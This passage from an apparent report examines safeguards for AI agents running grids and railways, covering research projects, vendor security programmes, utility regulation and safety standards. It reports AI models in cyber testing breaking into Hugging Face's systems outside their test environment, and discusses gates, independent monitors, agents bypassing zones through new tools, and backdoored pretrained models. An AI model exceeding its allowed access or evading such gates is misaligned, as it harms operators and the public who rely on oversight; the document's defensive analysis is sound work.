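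Such a firewall could help a grid gate by blocking other routes to the equipment, since TwinGridShield's guarantee holds only if every command passes through the gate. But the firewall would let through a correctly formatted command from an authorised AI agent, even if it would overload a line.

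## What joint projects ask of energy and transport companies

Any AI system that helps run a grid or railway, and any safeguard for it, depends on what the operator is willing to provide. Researchers can prove theorems about a gatekeeper or a firewall without help from industry, but only the operator knows which states of its network are unacceptable, how often its staff already let them happen, and which of its computers an outsider may connect to.

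In its 2024 call for applications, ARIA asked companies for knowledge, data and a way to put the results to use. AI4REALNET, an EU project, brings electricity, railway and air-traffic operators together to test AI on shared simulators. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering AI tools to utilities for finding flaws in software. These tools protect software from attackers but do not supervise an AI controller.

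### ARIA's terms for developers and end users

ARIA's call for proposals had one track for product developers and another for end users. Developers, from individual entrepreneurs to large companies, were to build a product for a particular industry. End users were organisations, such as a grid operator or a railway, that wanted to help shape the product without setting up a research team. An operator that wanted to build its own product could apply as a developer.

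ARIA expected a problem suitable for an early demonstration to meet seven criteria:

1. Engineers can start with a small version of the problem and enlarge it, for example by adding generators.
2. Scientists already understand the process and can measure it in enough detail.
3. Small errors at the start do not grow so fast that prediction becomes useless.
4. The work is critical to safety or to the business, and companies hold back from using AI because it is unreliable.
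5. The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
6. Successful use across the industry would be worth billions of pounds.
7. Some predictor or controller already exists for comparison, however rough or costly.

Grid balancing seems to meet all the criteria. ARIA's other candidates included updating network models as customers install rooftop solar, controlling railway signals, and flying aircraft autonomously. City driving fits the second and third criteria less well, because nobody has a settled model of what pedestrians will do next. ARIA still funded the University of York's study of AI drivers.

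The seventh criterion is harder for a company to meet than it looks, because dangerous mistakes are rare. If staff make one in 10,000 switching operations and the company carries out 5,000 a year, two years of records would contain one such mistake on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The company could not tell from these records whether an AI system was twice as safe as its staff or half as safe. It would also have to count more common events, such as lines that came within 5% of their limit.

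End users were to supply this baseline, provide information and data for the test problems and safety specifications, and help plan a credible route to deployment. Developers had to obtain data or simulators and design the tests that a controller would have to pass. ARIA planned to fund two to four teams in the second phase and hoped that an operator would be using a product in its daily work by 2028. It dropped that phase before any operator had to agree terms for live use.

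The intellectual property terms favoured the companies, which would own the models and control systems they built. ARIA asked only for a non-exclusive, non-commercial licence to use their data in early research elsewhere in the programme. ARIA and each team would agree on what the team could comfortably share. Other participants could see this "specification information" but could not share it outside the programme without the source's permission.

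An operator would still have reason to be careful, because its information could reach many other teams and the call does not specify what would happen to a model trained on its data after the research ended. These risks would matter for a map of a grid's weakest points, though perhaps not much for a railway timetable.

### AI4REALNET's shared simulators

AI4REALNET avoids some of this difficulty by testing AI on open simulators. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC coordinates the project, which began in October 2023 with money from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. The operators taking part include the transmission companies RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands, the Swiss and German railways, and the air traffic control company NAV Portugal.

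RTE developed the grid simulator, Grid2Op. In it, an AI agent can switch power lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside substations and change generators' output. The agent can also simulate a command before committing to it, much as a gate tests a command on a network twin. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects. In Flatland, a simplified railway simulator, the software has to reroute trains after breakdowns without letting them block one another. BlueSky, from Delft University of Technology, simulates air traffic.

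Researchers can repeat one another's experiments on these simulators, and operators do not have to hand over their real network data. But, as in Rafy's test of TwinGridShield, experiments on a simulator cannot reveal errors in its model of the network.

The project covers AI that recommends actions to a person, AI and staff that learn from each other, and AI that acts on its own under supervision. Staff from the operators help define the tasks and judge the prototypes. They can point out problems that a simulator's score leaves out. For example, a new train plan might save two minutes of delay but be useless because the dispatcher would have to phone ten drivers to arrange it.

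The project has published descriptions of its use cases, a framework for designing such systems, and experiments in the simulators. This is useful groundwork, but a good score in Grid2Op is weak evidence of how often an agent would make a dangerous mistake in RTE's control room.

### OpenAI's offer and the Hugging Face incident

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved organisations AI models for cyber defence. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to support organisations with few security resources, including water utilities and grid operators, and aims for them to use it within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the support is credits, access and training rather than cash. A week later, OpenAI offered half-price access to government bodies, including those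 that protect transport systems, so a city-owned metro could presumably qualify.

The models help staff review old code, investigate suspicious activity, and find and fix flaws that an attacker could exploit. A Daybreak model might well find a flaw that lets an intruder bypass a grid gate, but it would not check commands itself, as the gate does.

OpenAI's talks with utilities overlapped with a security incident in July 2026, when models the company was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI. *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, elektrik şebekelerinin güvenliği için enerji şirketleriyle görüşüyor*, TRT Haber's Turkish summary of a Politico report, describes the talks as following growing worry about attacks by autonomous AI.

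*Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026), the original report, gives a more complicated sequence. The talks began on 20 July, and that month OpenAI hosted security chiefs from a dozen large utilities in San Francisco. On 21 July, according to TRT Haber, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident dates the company's own discovery to 20 July. OpenAI therefore probably arranged the first meeting for other reasons, though Mak reports that the later ones were partly about autonomous attacks.

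At a second gathering, on 9 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to executives from Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy about preventing misuse of advanced models and about using Daybreak. Mak writes that the companies at the gathering serve more than half of the US population, a figure that also appears in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI was offering utilities protection against a threat to which its own products had contributed. It had announced the $1 billion on the same day as it released GPT-6 Astra, a model it puts in its highest category of cyber risk.

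POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, advises infrastructure operators to treat such escapes as near-misses. That seems right, although Hugging Face is not a utility and the incident does not show how well AI agents run a grid. The agents attacked a company outside their test environment, apparently without anyone intending it, so an operator should keep equipment passwords away from an agent and not rely on telling it to stay out. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) gives another reason for concern about utilities, a series of attacks on American water systems in which the attackers seem to have used AI.

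### Project Glasswing and the wait for patches

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026. Selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, to search their software for vulnerabilities. The project began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company added about 150 more in June, including power and water organisations, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

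Duke Energy and other American utilities got access to Anthropic's Mythos models in late summer, after asking the government and Anthropic for months. They are testing the models and building them into their cyber defences, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than sorting them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos rated 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. At those rates, a utility that received 100 warnings of serious flaws would have to separate the serious ones from nine false alarms and about 28 real but less serious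 flaws.

By then the maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explains that the usual 90-day period for fixes had only just begun and that some patches go unannounced, but also that maintainers are overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier is more suspicious of the data and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

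Utilities will probably take longer than open-source maintainers to fix flaws. The trade magazine POWER explains that patches for substations and power stations often require a planned outage, work by the vendor and a regulator's approval. If a company can update a controller only during one planned outage a year, a flaw found on a random date will stay unpatched for six months on average, even if the patch is ready the next day. Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so attackers may find the same flaws before the outage.

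To benefit from either programme, a utility has to know what software it runs, down to the version in each device. It also needs staff who can check the findings, and it has to schedule outages for installing patches.

### Why utilities can't spend freely on AI

American utilities often can't raise their prices to pay for new tools. Heatmap's *Doug Burgum Suggests the Supreme Court Will Kill Offshore Wind* describes the usual method, cost-of-service regulation, in which a regulator sets rates to cover the cost of providing the service. About a third of states regulate utilities as a whole this way, and all states use the method for transmission and distribution. In simplified form:

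allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a utility's rates cover $20 million a year of security spending, and it buys an AI tool that costs another $5 million a year. If its next rate review is two years away, its shareholders pay the extra $10 million in the meantime. At the review, the regulator may include the tool in future rates if it considers the spending prudent; otherwise the shareholders keep paying. A software subscription usually counts as an operating cost, so the utility earns no profit on it even if the regulator approves the spending, whereas it would on a new substation.

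OpenAI's subsidy postpones this problem. A utility that starts using Daybreak in the autumn of 2026 may have to pay for it from the following spring, possibly long before its next review. "We understand the utilities are different from the big banks," John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Mak.

For small utilities, a shortage of staff may be a bigger problem than cost. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) cites a senior US energy official who said that some rural municipal utilities serving military bases have one person working on IT. Free access to a model that finds hundreds of flaws would not give that person time to fix them.

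The same rules apply to a safeguard for an AI controller. A gate that prevents one blackout in ten years will probably show no benefit between two rate reviews, so the utility would need good trial evidence to persuade its regulator that the gate is worth buying.

### Access to data and independent monitoring

The operator has to decide what a supplier may see before the supplier can build or check anything. Infobae reports that utilities are still working out how to use Anthropic's models without exposing sensitive information about their networks. For a gate that tests an agent's commands on a digital twin of the network, the operator could keep the twin on its own computers and let the agent's supplier see only whether each command passed. Even then, a supplier that collected enough refusals could work out which lines are close to their limits.

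The operator also needs its own record of what its equipment does. Robert Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for operational technology. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that operators should install such monitoring before they add AI. Many companies already cannot reconstruct the cause of an incident, because they monitor their office networks but not their industrial equipment. An AI agent that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause to investigate.

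Lee reports that companies with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware attacks in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos has a financial interest in this argument, and the better-monitored companies may also have had more staff or better backups, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference.

But his main point holds without these figures. If a circuit breaker opens unexpectedly, the operator has to find out whether a worker, an intruder or the AI agent opened it, and cannot determine this from records the agent wrote. A separate monitor could also compare the commands the equipment carried out with those the gate released. If the equipment carried out a command from the agent that the gate had not released, the command must have bypassed the gate, which would break TwinGridShield's guarantee.

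A monitor that uses AI can be a weak point. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz, whose laboratory studies power system security, warns that some AI security tools give attackers new ways into a grid. His group has shown that false data can deceive AI systems. A monitor that only records commands and compares two lists does not need AI.

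### Trials, staff overrides and model updates

A grid operator could run an agent in shadow mode, as the AutomatedTrain project can run its obstacle detector. The operator would record the agent's proposals and compare them with what staff did. It would have to provide live data and experts to judge the differences, perhaps for a long time. At 500 proposals a day, the operator would need 600 days without a dangerous one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 is dangerous.

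Few AI suppliers keep a model unchanged for 600 days. If the supplier replaced the model after six months, the operator would have to start again or assume that the new version was at least as safe. That assumption is risky because the same instructions seemed to affect the Claude models in Xia's trials differently. An operator should therefore ask for notice of every update and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. It could also rely more on a conventional gate, whose test results stay valid when the agent changes.

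Staff must be able to overrule the AI and do the work themselves. On German railways, the dispatcher decides whether to follow ADA-PMB's recommendations, so staff practise this ability as part of their daily routine. They can lose it more easily when an agent acts alone. Lee recommends that companies stay able to operate without AI, and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cited risk in "growing dependency". A company could schedule regular shifts without the agent and measure how well its staff manage. Work would be somewhat less efficient on those days, but without such practice staff may be unable to take over when they need to.

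### Incident reports and liability

An operator sees only its own incidents, while an AI supplier may have hundreds of customers using the same model. If the model proposes a dangerous switching action at one utility, the others need to hear about it quickly. According to S&P Global, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a channel for infrastructure operators, the federal government and leading AI companies to coordinate patches for vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether the channel covers unsafe proposals from an agent that nobody has hacked, so contracts would have to require suppliers and operators to report them.

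Outside organisations may also need such reports, as San Francisco's transport agency did after the city's blackout. Neighbouring grid operators could reasonably ask for data on an AI agent whose switching affects their networks.

ARIA's call did not divide liability for accidents in live use. Suppose a utility buys an agent from one company and a gate from another. The agent proposes to open a line, and the gate approves because it relies on the utility's outdated rating for a neighbouring line, which then fails. Each company can blame another. A contract could make the utility responsible for its records, the gate's supplier for applying the limits correctly, and the agent's supplier for any update it made without notice. The gate's log and the independent monitor would help show which of these had gone wrong.

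Lee also advises operators to ask what warranties they have if an AI supplier goes out of business or its product suddenly becomes unavailable. A warranty from a failed company is worth little, so the operator still needs a way to run without the product.

Even a solvent supplier may accept only a small part of the risk. If a contract limits its liability to one year's fees of $2 million and a blackout causes $50 million of damage, the utility has to cover the other $48 million itself or through insurance. It might then ask its regulator to let it recover its costs through customers' rates. The regulator would ask whether relying on the AI had been prudent, and the results of the shadow trial would be among the utility's best evidence.

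## Functional safety and security standards for an AI safeguard

An electricity company that puts a safeguard in front of an AI agent has to convince its regulator, its insurer and its own engineers that the safeguard works. No single standard covers all the risks of AI in operational technology, as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) points out, so the company has to combine several. Some standards deal with how often a safety function may fail, some deal with how well it resists attackers, and some deal with how the company organises its work.

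A hypothetical company illustrates what each standard requires. Its agent proposes 500 switching commands a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, as in the introduction's example. An unsafe command might overload a line or energise one that a crew is working on. A safeguard reads each command together with the grid data and the day's maintenance notes, then approves or refuses it. Unlike TwinGridShield, this safeguard is itself an AI system. The company will accept one unsafe command reaching its equipment every 100 years.

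### IEC 61508 and its failure rates

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, and the rail and car standards adapt its approach. It is organized around safety functions, each of which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in one specific hazardous event. For an AI safeguard on a power grid, one safety function might be to block any command that would overload a line. Engineers work out how much risk the function has to remove, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

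Under the standard, engineers rate a safety function by the probability that it fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and by the number of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
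| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The agent proposes an unsafe command every two days, so the hourly scale applies. If every missed command counts as a dangerous failure, one miss in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1. Even this is demanding, because the agent would propose about 18,250 unsafe commands in a century and the safeguard could miss only one.

The safeguard would not need to be nearly as reliable if the agent proposed far fewer unsafe commands. If the agent proposed only one a year, a miss rate of 1 in 100 would meet the company's target.

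### Why tests cannot reach the top grades

Suppose a safeguard fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below some value, the company needs a failure-free run long enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The upper limit for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a failure-free test run has to last about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or some 34,000 years on one unit. A thousand identical units would need 34 years, with no changes to the software in that time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software long before language models were proposed for control rooms.

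The company's own target requires 300 years of live operation, or about 55,000 independent unsafe commands without a miss. A simulator could generate that many commands in a day. But the result would depend on whether the simulated mistakes resemble the agent's real ones, and whether the simulator labels them correctly, which was the weakness of Rafy's test of TwinGridShield.

IEC 61508 does not rely on such tests for software. Hardware parts wear out at random, and engineers can calculate a failure rate from records of similar parts. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same cause produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. The standard therefore lists methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing a program, and the recommendations become stricter as the SIL rises.

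Many of these methods start from a specification, so they do not suit a learned safeguard. A company with a learned safeguard therefore cannot fully use the standard's alternative to test hours, and it cannot collect enough test hours for the top grades either. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

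### Common-cause failures under IEC 61508

The company might run two safeguards and require both to approve each command. IEC 61508 estimates how much this helps with a factor called β, the share of one safeguard's dangerous failures that would also disable the other:

rate of common-cause failures = β × λ

If each computer fails dangerously once in a million hours and β is 5%, the two fail together at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate limits the pair to SIL 3 at best, however rarely the two computers fail independently. Engineers estimate β with a checklist that gives credit for precautions such as separate cables and different technologies, and the result is usually no more than 10%.

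That method was designed for hardware. If both computers run the same trained model, they make the same mistakes, so β for those mistakes is 100% and the second computer does not help. Two different models may not be much better. Hossain and colleagues found that leading language models tend to be wrong in the same cases. A checklist that gave credit for buying the models from different suppliers could produce a β far too low, and the company would badly overestimate its safety.

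### Placing the safety claim on a simple gate

The company can avoid much of this difficulty by adding a conventional gate like TwinGridShield after the learned safeguard. The equipment carries out a command only if both approve it, so the learned safeguard can block additional commands but can't let through any that the gate rejects.

IEC 61508 lets engineers treat an ordinary control system as outside the safety function if they keep the safety system sufficiently independent of it and claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one per 100,000 hours for the control system. The agent in the example makes an unsafe proposal every 48 hours, which is far more often, but the company only has to show how often this happens and does not have to verify the agent's reasoning.

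The agent's error rate still matters, because if an update raised it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, ten times as many unsafe commands would reach the equipment. A company that assumed nothing about the agent would have to treat all 500 daily commands as unsafe, and its safeguards could then miss no more than 1 in 18 million.

Suppose the company can show that the conventional gate misses at most 1 unsafe command in 1,000. The gate would then miss about 18 in a century, and the learned safeguard would have to catch all but one of those. About 55 independent test cases without a miss would support this claim, compared with 55,000 if the learned safeguard worked alone. All 55 must be commands the gate has missed, because tests on ordinary overloads would not show how the learned safeguard performs in the cases where the company depends on it.

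The gate's miss rate also has to include misses caused by errors in its data, so the company needs evidence that its line ratings are right as well as evidence about the program.

A power-flow calculation cannot detect some hazards. Suppose 1 in 10 unsafe commands would energise a line that a crew is working on, and only a free-text maintenance note mentions the crew. The gate would miss all of these commands, about 1,825 in a century. Even if the company reserved its one allowed failure for this hazard, it would need about 5,500 test cases to show that the learned safeguard was good enough.

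A cheaper solution is to turn the note into data that a simple program can check. Control systems commonly let staff tag a line so that nobody can switch it. If the crew cannot start work until the tag is in place, the gate can block every command for that line without interpreting the note. The learned safeguard could still check the notes for crews whose tags are missing.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies the example

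TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways, by what the AI is used for and by how well engineers can verify the technology. The table gives its usage levels, with illustrations from the electricity company:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to decide automatically | A learned safeguard that approves or refuses commands |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to decide automatically | A model that warns of a possible fault in the gate |
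| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the gate |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The switching agent |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A program on a separate computer that summarises old incidents |

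The agent is at Level C because its mistakes determine how often the gate has to act. The report gives a change in this "demand rate" as its example of Level C.

The technology class depends on whether existing safety standards are enough to verify the AI. They are enough for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. One system can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

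The learned safeguard is therefore at Level A1 when it works alone. If its network is Class III, the report gives no way to use it in that role. If the network is Class II, the company must work out suitable requirements using the report's chapters on testing, monitoring and system design. If the safety claim depends only on the conventional gate, the learned safeguard moves to Level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. If the company still relies on the learned safeguard to catch those 18 missed commands, it stays at A1.

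The classification table in TR 5469 also permits learning during operation only at Level D. A safeguard that adjusted itself after every refusal would gradually move away from the behaviour engineers had tested. An agent at Level C may not learn during operation either, so the company would have to train a new version separately and install it as an update.

TR 5469 calls a gate a "supervisor". The supervisor can be a technical control or a person, and a simulation can show that person what each decision would lead to. But people can add risk. In the report's example, a driver who does not know about ice on the road takes over from an automated car because its caution seems pointless. Similarly, control-room staff might override a refusal because they do not know about the crew on the line.

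TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements that a company could be certified against. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part gives guidance and covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as the simple gate does here. The third part contains examples. The comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, and the text can still change before publication. A copy of the British catalogue from August 2026 still listed TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current.

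### IEC 62443: keeping attackers away from the safeguard

The calculations above assume that nobody tampers with the safeguard. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, covers tampering. Under it, a company divides its systems into zones with similar security needs and controls every connection, or conduit, between them. The example might have one zone for the agent, one for the two safeguards and one for the switching equipment. The only conduit from the agent would lead to the safeguards.

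Each zone gets a target security level according to the attacker it should withstand:

- **Level 1:** accidental or casual misuse.
- **Level 2:** a deliberate attack with simple means and general skills.
- **Level 3:** a sophisticated attack by people who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources.
- **Level 4:** the same kind of attack with extensive resources and strong motivation.

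For a safeguard on a transmission grid, the company would probably choose Level 3 or 4. It would then need a diagram of its zones, a risk assessment for each zone, evidence of how people and programs prove their identity, and tests that try to get around the controls. TwinGridShield's guarantee assumes that every command passes through the gate and that the equipment accepts commands from nowhere else, and this evidence supports both assumptions.

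Engineers cannot convert a security level into a SIL, because a security level is not a failure rate. A safeguard at Security Level 4 could resist every intruder and still approve an overload that the agent proposed by mistake. IEC 62443 also requires systems to validate their inputs, but false readings like those in Xia's simulated attacks can look normal.

Agents are also hard to fit into zones, because engineers draw the zones in advance. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, points out that an agent's tools, its reach and the chain of agents it delegates to are determined while it runs. If staff gave the agent access to a supplier's remote-maintenance program, it might be able to reach the equipment by a route that the zone diagram does not show. The company would have to treat each new tool as a new conduit and assess it before use.

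### NERC CIP on the North American grid

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for the bulk electric system, which consists mainly of the transmission network, large power stations and their control centres. They cover a device if its loss or misuse could disturb reliable operation within 15 minutes. They would therefore cover a safeguard that releases switching commands on a transmission grid. Xia's gate would mostly fall outside the standards, because it was designed for a local grid.

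According to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, almost all the CIP standards predate modern AI and neither permit nor forbid it. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy after an executive order of October 2023, focus on how AI could help keep the grid reliable. As comments, they create no requirements for a safeguard.

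The company would have to document who can access the safeguard, record its software and every change to it, and check it for vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), these duties may be hard to meet when a supplier updates its AI model often or the model runs with little human oversight. If the company retrained its safeguard every month, it would have to document and test twelve changes a year. The records would not show whether the retrained model missed more overloads than before.

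Where the safeguard runs also affects compliance. CIP auditors examine evidence from individual devices, according to another Energy Central post, from November 2025. A cloud service cannot supply that evidence because it moves between devices and data centres. By the post's estimate, about seven fairly small changes to the standards would solve the problem. Until the standards change, a learned safeguard too large for the company's own computers might fail an audit however well it judged commands. A power-flow gate can easily run on a computer in the control centre.

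The company must also assess its suppliers under the CIP-013-2 standard. T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* warns that a pretrained model from a public source may contain a backdoor that activates only on particular inputs. A questionnaire about the supplier's security practices would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Ordinary tests would probably miss it too, since a tester would have to happen on the right input. A separate conventional gate would limit the damage by refusing an overload even if a backdoor made the learned safeguard approve it.

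### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A supplier might offer the company a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. To earn one, an organisation has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct problems. An auditor checks that these processes exist and that the organisation follows them.

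The certificate covers the supplier's organisation, not its safeguard. Two suppliers could both hold it even if one's safeguard misses 1 unsafe command in 10,000 and the other's misses 1 in 3, as long as both had set their own targets, measured the results and documented their decisions. The electricity company therefore still needs each safeguard's measured miss rate.

Two recent papers identify the same gap in standards and frameworks for AI agents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards set out what an organisation should govern, but not where a system should check an approval, how it should block an unsafe action, or what evidence it should keep for reconstructing a disputed decision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not prescribe a common way to govern agents while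 they run. It proposes rules that a computer can enforce, traceable decisions, referral to people, and authority that grows in steps.

An ISO/IEC 42001 management system is still useful because it can provide evidence that somebody is responsible for retesting the safeguard after an update and does so. If nobody has that responsibility, a safeguard that worked well in its first test may become unsafe.

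### AAIGF-E and other attempts to fill the gaps

These documents overlap a good deal. Suhail Ahmad Rana, a security specialist, published the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) in April 2026 to bring them together. It maps 111 controls in 11 areas of risk to five frameworks: NERC CIP, IEC 62443, ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

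Rana, in *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, presents AAIGF-E as a supplement to CIP. He argues that no mandatory standard for the bulk electric system covers whether someone has altered a model, whether its performance has drifted, or how its output influences staff. Controls covering these issues would add checks on the learned safeguard that CIP's records of software changes do not provide. A paper he published in May compares the controls with CIP one by one to find the gaps.

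A mapping like this helps a company see which work it has already done for another standard, but it is not evidence that the controls make a safeguard miss fewer unsafe commands. Rana also sells advice on AI governance and is offering pilot assessments, so he has an interest in companies adopting the framework. The most useful evidence would come from utilities that had applied the controls and then measured whether doing so revealed faults that CIP audits had missed.

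In August 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, launched SAFERai.power, a project with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators. EPRI (2026) plans to produce a list of risk scenarios and failure modes, an open-source assessment tool, and templates for the evidence that an AI system's supplier and its user should each provide. It intends to draw on existing standards, including IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 42001, so that companies don't each have to invent their own assessment. In *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, seeks comments on proposed good-practice guidance.

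The templates may be the most valuable part, because neither the supplier of the learned safeguard nor the electricity company can make the whole safety argument alone. The supplier knows what data the safeguard was trained on, while the company knows which lines are out for maintenance and how its staff respond to refusals.

### An assurance case for the electricity company

An assurance case brings this evidence together in one argument. The company's main claim might be that no more than one unsafe command reaches the equipment every 100 years. Engineers break it down into smaller claims that they can support separately:

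| Claim | Evidence | Helpful standards |
|---|---|---|
| The simple gate misses at most 1 unsafe command in 1,000 | Specification, code review, tests and measurements of line ratings | IEC 61508 |
| The learned safeguard catches all but 1 in 18 of the commands that the gate misses | Records of the training data and tests on commands that the gate has missed | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| No command can reach the equipment another way | Zone diagram, access records and attempted break-ins | IEC 62443 and NERC CIP |
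| The company repeats its tests after every update | Change records and internal audits | NERC CIP and ISO/IEC 42001 |

If the third claim is false, the first two are of little use, since commands could bypass both safeguards. The second claim is the hardest to support because no standard yet gives a settled method for a learned component.

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building such arguments. One of them, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system. Engineers define the conditions the system will operate in, find the scenarios that could lead to harm, and decide how it should stay safe in each. They derive safety requirements from these decisions and show that the design meets them, even when parts fail or the system leaves its intended conditions. After a major blackout, for example, the network twin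 may no longer match the real grid. The company would have to show that the safeguards detect this and hand control of switching to staff.

The York group's other method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers the learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers produce evidence and explain why it is good enough.

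Suppose the company relies on the learned safeguard to read maintenance notes. The safety requirement would state how often the safeguard may overlook a crew. The data would have to include notes from every depot, with local abbreviations and spelling mistakes. The company would verify the safeguard on notes that the developers had not seen during training. Before deployment, it would check that the safeguard still worked with the control room's real message system, which might cut off long notes before the sentence about the crew.

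AMLAS does not set acceptance thresholds, so an assessor still has to judge whether notes from two years and six depots represent those that crews will write next winter. Safe.trAIn's engineers faced the same difficulty in deciding how many errors in the training labels were acceptable.

The company can also use the structure of the argument to work out which evidence to renew after a change. If it replaces the agent, it has to measure again how often the agent proposes unsafe commands, because the 100-year figure depends on that rate. It also has to check that the new agent's mistakes resemble those it used to test the safeguards, but it can keep the evidence about the gate's code. If it retrains the learned safeguard, most of the evidence for the second claim is out of date. Until the tests are complete, the company should let the new version only refuse commands, and the argument should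 not rely on it to catch unsafe ones.

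## Laws and government guidance for AI in energy and transport

From December 2027, a company that sells a learned safeguard to a European grid operator will probably have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will not apply to a conventional gate sold for the same job, because such a program is not AI under the Act. The United States and Britain have mostly issued voluntary guidance on AI in infrastructure, but older binding rules, such as NERC's security standards, still apply to the computers involved.

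The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended it in July 2026, changing the definition of a safety component and postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

### When a grid safeguard is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that make a system high-risk. One entry covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Since the amendment, a component of a product or of an AI system counts as a safety component if it meets either of two conditions:

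- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The electricity company described earlier has a switching agent, a learned safeguard and a conventional gate. The learned safeguard meets the first condition because its purpose is to block commands that could, for example, energise a line while a crew is working on it. It would almost certainly be high-risk.

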